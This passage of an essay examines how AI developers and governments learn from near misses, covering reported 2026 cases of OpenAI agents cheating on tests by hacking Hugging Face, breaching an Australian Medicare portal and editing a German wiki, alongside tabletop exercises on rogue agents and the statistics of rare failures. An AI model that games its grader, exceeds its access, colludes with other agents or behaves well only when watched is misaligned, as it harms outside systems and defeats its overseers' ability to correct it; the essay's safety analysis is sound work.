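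The grader's lapse matters because training can reinforce whatever a grader rewards. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's agents may have hacked Hugging Face because graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. An AI developer that overlooks a near miss during training loses a chance to learn, as an airline would, and the model may also learn to repeat the behavior.

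Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of another case. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that included non-public material. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the government on September 10, 83 days after the breach, at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the prime minister's anger at the delay.

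These cases reveal a lot about how developers might lose control of current agents. The agents in the July incident found previously unknown software flaws, divided up work and persuaded one another to ignore their doubts, although some refused to take part. Each of those abilities could help in a takeover. But according to OpenAI, the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tests. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer, because they had misunderstood how the test was scored. That makes the incident weak evidence about whether a future system would seek power for its own sake.

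The agents also left a great deal of evidence, which fits Barak's expectation that weaker systems will give themselves away. But nearly two months passed between the team's first observations and July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A more capable system that hid its aims might never appear in such a record.

### Do warning shots lead to action?

Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers expect governments to accept strict and costly rules only after harmful incidents or near misses. The events of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI paused part of its training, moved staff to safety and security work, and began requiring monitoring of agents' reasoning in more of its tests. A journalist quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz reported that training of the company's next model, Astra, had stopped for two weeks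 and that a larger training run was still on hold. Australia set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

The interruption to Astra was short, however, and by mid-October the model was OpenAI's flagship. Mengesha also doubts that institutions can rely on learning by doing when incidents are becoming more severe and there is less time to respond. He wants companies and governments to agree on how they will coordinate before the incident that would normally prompt such an agreement.

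Repeated incidents can also make people less alarmed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalization of deviance. People gradually come to accept a practice that breaks safety norms because no disaster follows. NASA's engineers had documented erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets, but each shuttle that returned safely made the next launch easier to approve, and this could happen without managers being reckless.

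*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same conditions. Competition puts the burden of proof on people who want to slow down, and each model released without catastrophe lowers the apparent need for caution. Information about danger can stay within one team, much as the observations of the message board did at OpenAI. Companies also write and enforce many of the safety policies meant to restrain them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a similar risk among users, whose reliance on AI can grow with every satisfactory result while serious failures remain too rare to correct it. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure how reliance grows.

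OpenAI's decision not to announce that its agents had taken over a German coding wiki looks like normalization. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained its silence by saying the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". An incident's similarity to earlier ones is a poor reason not to announce it, since a repeated failure shows that the problem is not isolated. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for an earlier set of disclosures and for pausing internal use of a model while it built safeguards, but he also wrote "We have become numb to all this," meaning that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when misalignment causes practical trouble.

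Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. They chose three famous disasters, which show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. AI developers also discuss their own risks much more than NASA or Boeing did. They propose using public documents to test whether companies change their safety policies in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or loosen them in response to competitors, which would suggest normalization of deviance. OpenAI's stricter monitoring after July counts as learning on this test, but one company's response over a few months is too little evidence to judge the industry.

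### Who records AI near misses?

AI researchers often want to copy aviation's system for reporting close calls. Pilots and others can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and outsiders can analyze the anonymized reports. Barkett and colleagues recommend an equivalent for AI that is anonymous, blame-free and designed to find lessons about the whole system.

Older public databases of AI incidents concentrated on harm that had already happened. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but did not track near misses. They proposed that developers report near misses to governments, independent experts, and other developers who share information in return. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, now runs a monitor with a separate category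 for hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) puts a company's warning about its future models in that category. The monitor draws on news articles, so it is likely to miss events that developers keep to themselves.

Developers have the best information about these events, many of which leave traces only in the developers' own logs. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework, in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says the company also began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. But the framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas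 Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. He wants legislators to expand them. First accounts can also be incomplete. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later acknowledged their incidents had gone further than they first said.

METR's catalogue is independent of the developers, but it relies mostly on what they publish. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

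Even with a good reporting system, a rise in near-miss reports is as hard to interpret as a fall. Reports of close calls in NASA's database more than doubled in a decade, and the reason was unclear in a *New York Times* analysis quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog. The same problem makes it unwise to rank AI developers by the number of incidents they disclose. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach after going back through billions of runs, and a company that never did such a search could have far fewer incidents to disclose.

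## Can simulations and imagined scenarios stand in for experience?

People can also study disasters that have not happened, which March and colleagues called hypothetical histories. They can write a scenario, play out a crisis in an exercise, or put an AI system in a staged situation. A written scenario contains only what its writers know or guess. The designers of an exercise invent the crisis but not the players' reactions, so they can learn something about the people who would have to respond. Testers can observe how an AI system behaves in a staged situation, but they still have to guess which situations matter.

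### Putting a price on an imagined disaster

Many AI scenarios come without probabilities. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI and compared them by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to stop. The categories run from "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, to "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. They chose not to estimate the likelihood of any scenario. They wanted to give officials a shared vocabulary, because people without an agreed definition of losing control may overlook an early warning or raise a false alarm. Controllers failed to report the near miss over La Guardia for a similar reason.

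*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the likelihood and cost of imagined disasters. It divides possible disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. Given unlimited time, history would reveal them all. Until then, people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. Under the proposal, one group would write detailed stories about disasters nobody has considered. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. The organizers would add these estimates to the total, publish them and start on another story.

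The US government already does part of this for terrorism, by requiring insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. In Carpenter and colleagues' example, a car bomb explodes on a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It scatters radioactive cesium-137 up to 200 meters in every direction, and a light wind carries it about ten kilometers northeast. Insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

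An insurer can learn from a scenario this specific because it has records of the buildings and employees it covers. When it adds up its policies under the radioactive cloud, it may find that one bomb could bankrupt it. The government asks mainly about the size of the loss, but Carpenter and colleagues also want its probability, and an insurer has no such records for estimating that.

They start from a standard insurance formula for total losses:

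X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, summed from i = 1 to i = N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss over a period of length t, N(t) is the random number of disasters in that period, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th disaster. In the simplest version, disasters arrive independently at a constant average rate, and each loss is an independent draw from the same distribution. The expected total is the rate times the length of the period times the average loss. If one kind of disaster happens on average once in 200 years and costs $40 billion, the expected loss over ten years is 10/200 × $40 billion, or $2 billion. There is about a 95 percent chance that the decade passes without any such disaster, so an analyst who looks only at past losses will probably put the figure at zero.

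Carpenter and colleagues prove that, on average, analysts who don't write scenarios will arrive at a lower figure than the underwriters. For example, an analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of this disaster anyway will, on average, count only $0.5 billion of the $2 billion. But the proof compares the analyst's figure with the underwriters' figure, not with the true expected loss, and it favors the underwriters only if their errors average out to zero. If the disaster really happens once in 2,000 years, the true expected loss is $0.2 billion, and the analyst's average of $0.5 billion is closer to it than the underwriters' $2 billion. Nobody would find out, because, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, an imagined disaster provides "no reality check".

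Analysts can estimate the missing numbers using data from similar technologies. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse that replaces ordinary picking machines with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts with the ordinary machines' record and adds a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts choose that probability by judgment and revise it as the robots build up their own record. This is reasonable for failures that happen often enough to leave a record. For a catastrophe, the experts' first guess may be the only estimate they ever have, and running the simulation more times will not make it more accurate.

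Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart to guard against exaggeration, since people who did not write a frightening story can more easily call it improbable. That is sensible, but in explaining how it would help, they assume that underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined disaster grows. The errors seem at least as likely to grow, because nobody has any data on the largest disasters.

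The simple formula also leaves out clusters of disasters, which could occur when attackers find a new software flaw or when a damaged power grid disrupts the banks. Carpenter and colleagues think a more complicated version could handle these. They find it harder to account for an AI system that knows which scenarios people have imagined, because it might avoid every plan people have prepared for and choose one that nobody has written down. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make it harder for others to check and improve them.

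A one-shot catastrophe fits the formula especially badly. Adding up losses makes sense if the world continues after each one, and Carpenter and colleagues require the average loss to be finite. Any figure for the loss from human extinction would be arbitrary, and a large enough one would outweigh all the other losses combined. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to adopt the strictest possible rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world, and say that analysts should also consider how people would respond.

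A scenario can still show where somebody could intervene. In another of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The developer could watch for such requests and alert security agencies, who could then monitor the laboratories the terrorist might use. People can identify these safeguards without knowing the odds of an attack, although they would need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on them.

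### Playing out a crisis

RAND, a US research institute, runs exercises in which people respond to an imaginary AI crisis. Girven, who works on the series, wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 of them over the past year, using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

For two hours, the players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and advise the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody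 knows their goals.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If AI agents had acted on their own, the players wanted China's help in locking down networks before the agents spread further. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines and unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure, but they did not know which these were or whether the government could do it.

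The players saw their best responses to different attackers as incompatible, so a wrong guess about the attacker's identity could be very damaging. This result is more useful than the players' arguments over who the attacker was, which were predictable because the designers had withheld the answer. OpenAI was slow to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that the designers chose a realistic problem.

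The exercise is weaker evidence about how a real government would behave, because only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs were current or former officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations. The four runs are also not four pieces of evidence that AI agents could spread in this way, since the designers told every group that this had happened.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises with more senior players. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download,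 so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

Nobody had agreed beforehand on a threshold for a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating whether they faced one when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Australia's government similarly depended on OpenAI for news of the Medicare breach. Ministers have reason to set a threshold or demand better information before any crisis occurs, even if they find FlowGPT implausible, and they can do both.

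### What a thousand clean tests show

Developers can test an AI system far more often than officials can play out a crisis. If the system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with n clean tests at 95 percent confidence. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

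Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has seen in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people and warns against concluding that a drug is harmless because a trial found no side effects. The rule gives an upper bound rather than a best estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

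To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion, developers would need three billion clean tests. Researchers can sometimes manage with fewer tests by deliberately making the failure more common. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often a small language model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They steered the sampling toward such text and then corrected for the steering. In a simplified example, the model normally produces a certain kind of output once in a million attempts, and steering raises this to once in ten. The researchers then count each such output as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. A thousand attempts will yield about a hundred examples to study, whereas without steering they would almost certainly yield none. But researchers must know what they are looking for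 and how to measure it. A formula can score how hard a sentence is to read, but there is no comparable formula for whether a model is planning to deceive someone.

The 3/n bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. If one real situation in a hundred is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the system fails in half of those, its real failure rate is at least 0.5 percent. That is above the 0.3 percent bound from a thousand tests without a failure, and another million tests of the familiar kind would not reveal the problem. The tests must also be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test.

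Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that developers' safety tests cover only the hazards that testers have anticipated and may miss abilities that a system conceals. Researchers have also found that AI models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested. If a model behaves well for that reason, its test results show only how it acts when it thinks someone is watching. Making Bob mock dictator of his town has the same problem, and running more tests does not solve it.

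### How airliners became reliable

The same limits apply to aircraft, yet airliners almost never crash because of a technical failure. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) argues that engineers cannot establish such extreme reliability through tests and models, and that other dangerous technologies cannot easily copy how aviation achieved it. He set out the reasoning earlier in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017).

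US regulators expect a critical system in an airliner to run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. A single test system would take 114,000 years to run that long, and by the 3/n rule it would need three times as long to support the claim at 95 percent confidence. Engineers therefore test a component and its backup separately and multiply their chances of failing, as reactor analysts do with generators. Two chances of one in 10,000 give a one in 100 million chance that both fail, but again only if the failures are independent. Birds fly in flocks, so a plane that hits one bird with its left engine is more likely to hit another with its right. Engineers test a single engine by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but they disagree about which birds to use, how many and how fast.

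In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls the difficulty a "march of nines". To get from 99.99 to 99.999 percent reliability, engineers must allow for events ten times rarer, and ten times rarer again for each further nine. Eventually they come to something that nobody thought to test.

Airlines found these things by flying. Manufacturers changed their designs slowly, airlines flew them for a huge number of hours, and investigators studied what went wrong. After two De Havilland Comets crashed in 1953 and 1954, engineers learned that rectangular windows caused cracks at the corners, which their pressure tests had not shown. According to Downer, regulators who approve a new airliner today are in effect relying on the record of the very similar airliners that came before it.

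Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had no similar predecessors. It flew for 24 years before its only fatal crash, in 2000, but it made only about 50,000 flights in total. Even if all of them had been safe, by the 3/n rule they could not have ruled out a rate of one crash in every 17,000 flights. Downer puts the number of Boeing 737 flights over the same period at about 232 million. At Concorde's rate of one crash per 50,000 flights, 737s would have crashed more than 4,600 times. A single crash is weak evidence for a rate, but it fits Downer's view that engineers who abandon a familiar design also lose much of what they learned from it. He thinks nuclear engineers are in a worse position still, with only about 400 reactors operating in 2011 and large differences between them.

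AI developers gain experience much faster than reactor operators, because millions of people can use a new model within weeks. But aviation's method depends on stable designs, and AI developers change their models too often to have them. Even with a stable design, they could not use this method to learn from a catastrophe that allows no second try.

### Trials where failure costs less

Airliner manufacturers waited until air forces had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them, even though both were expected to make planes lighter and save fuel. Fly-by-wire controls replace the mechanical links between the pilot and the wings with electronic signals. Military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners because their designers accept more risk in return for an advantage in combat, and Downer describes them as an unofficial test program for civil aviation.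 He uses the example to illustrate how cautious manufacturers are, but it also shows that an industry can learn much of what it needs in a setting where failures do less harm.

In these trials, air forces flew real aircraft rather than simulating the flights, just as the crew of Apollo 10 flew a real lunar module close to the Moon before anyone tried to land. Calculation alone was enough for physicists to decide whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they could draw on well-tested physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a new model's goals.

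A developer that copied the airliner manufacturers would keep a new kind of AI system out of power grids and weapons until it had a long record in less dangerous work. This could prevent many accidents, because a mistake in a warehouse usually does less harm than the same mistake in a power station. This approach would help much less with a system that could take over if it tried, since that system would be dangerous in the warehouse too.
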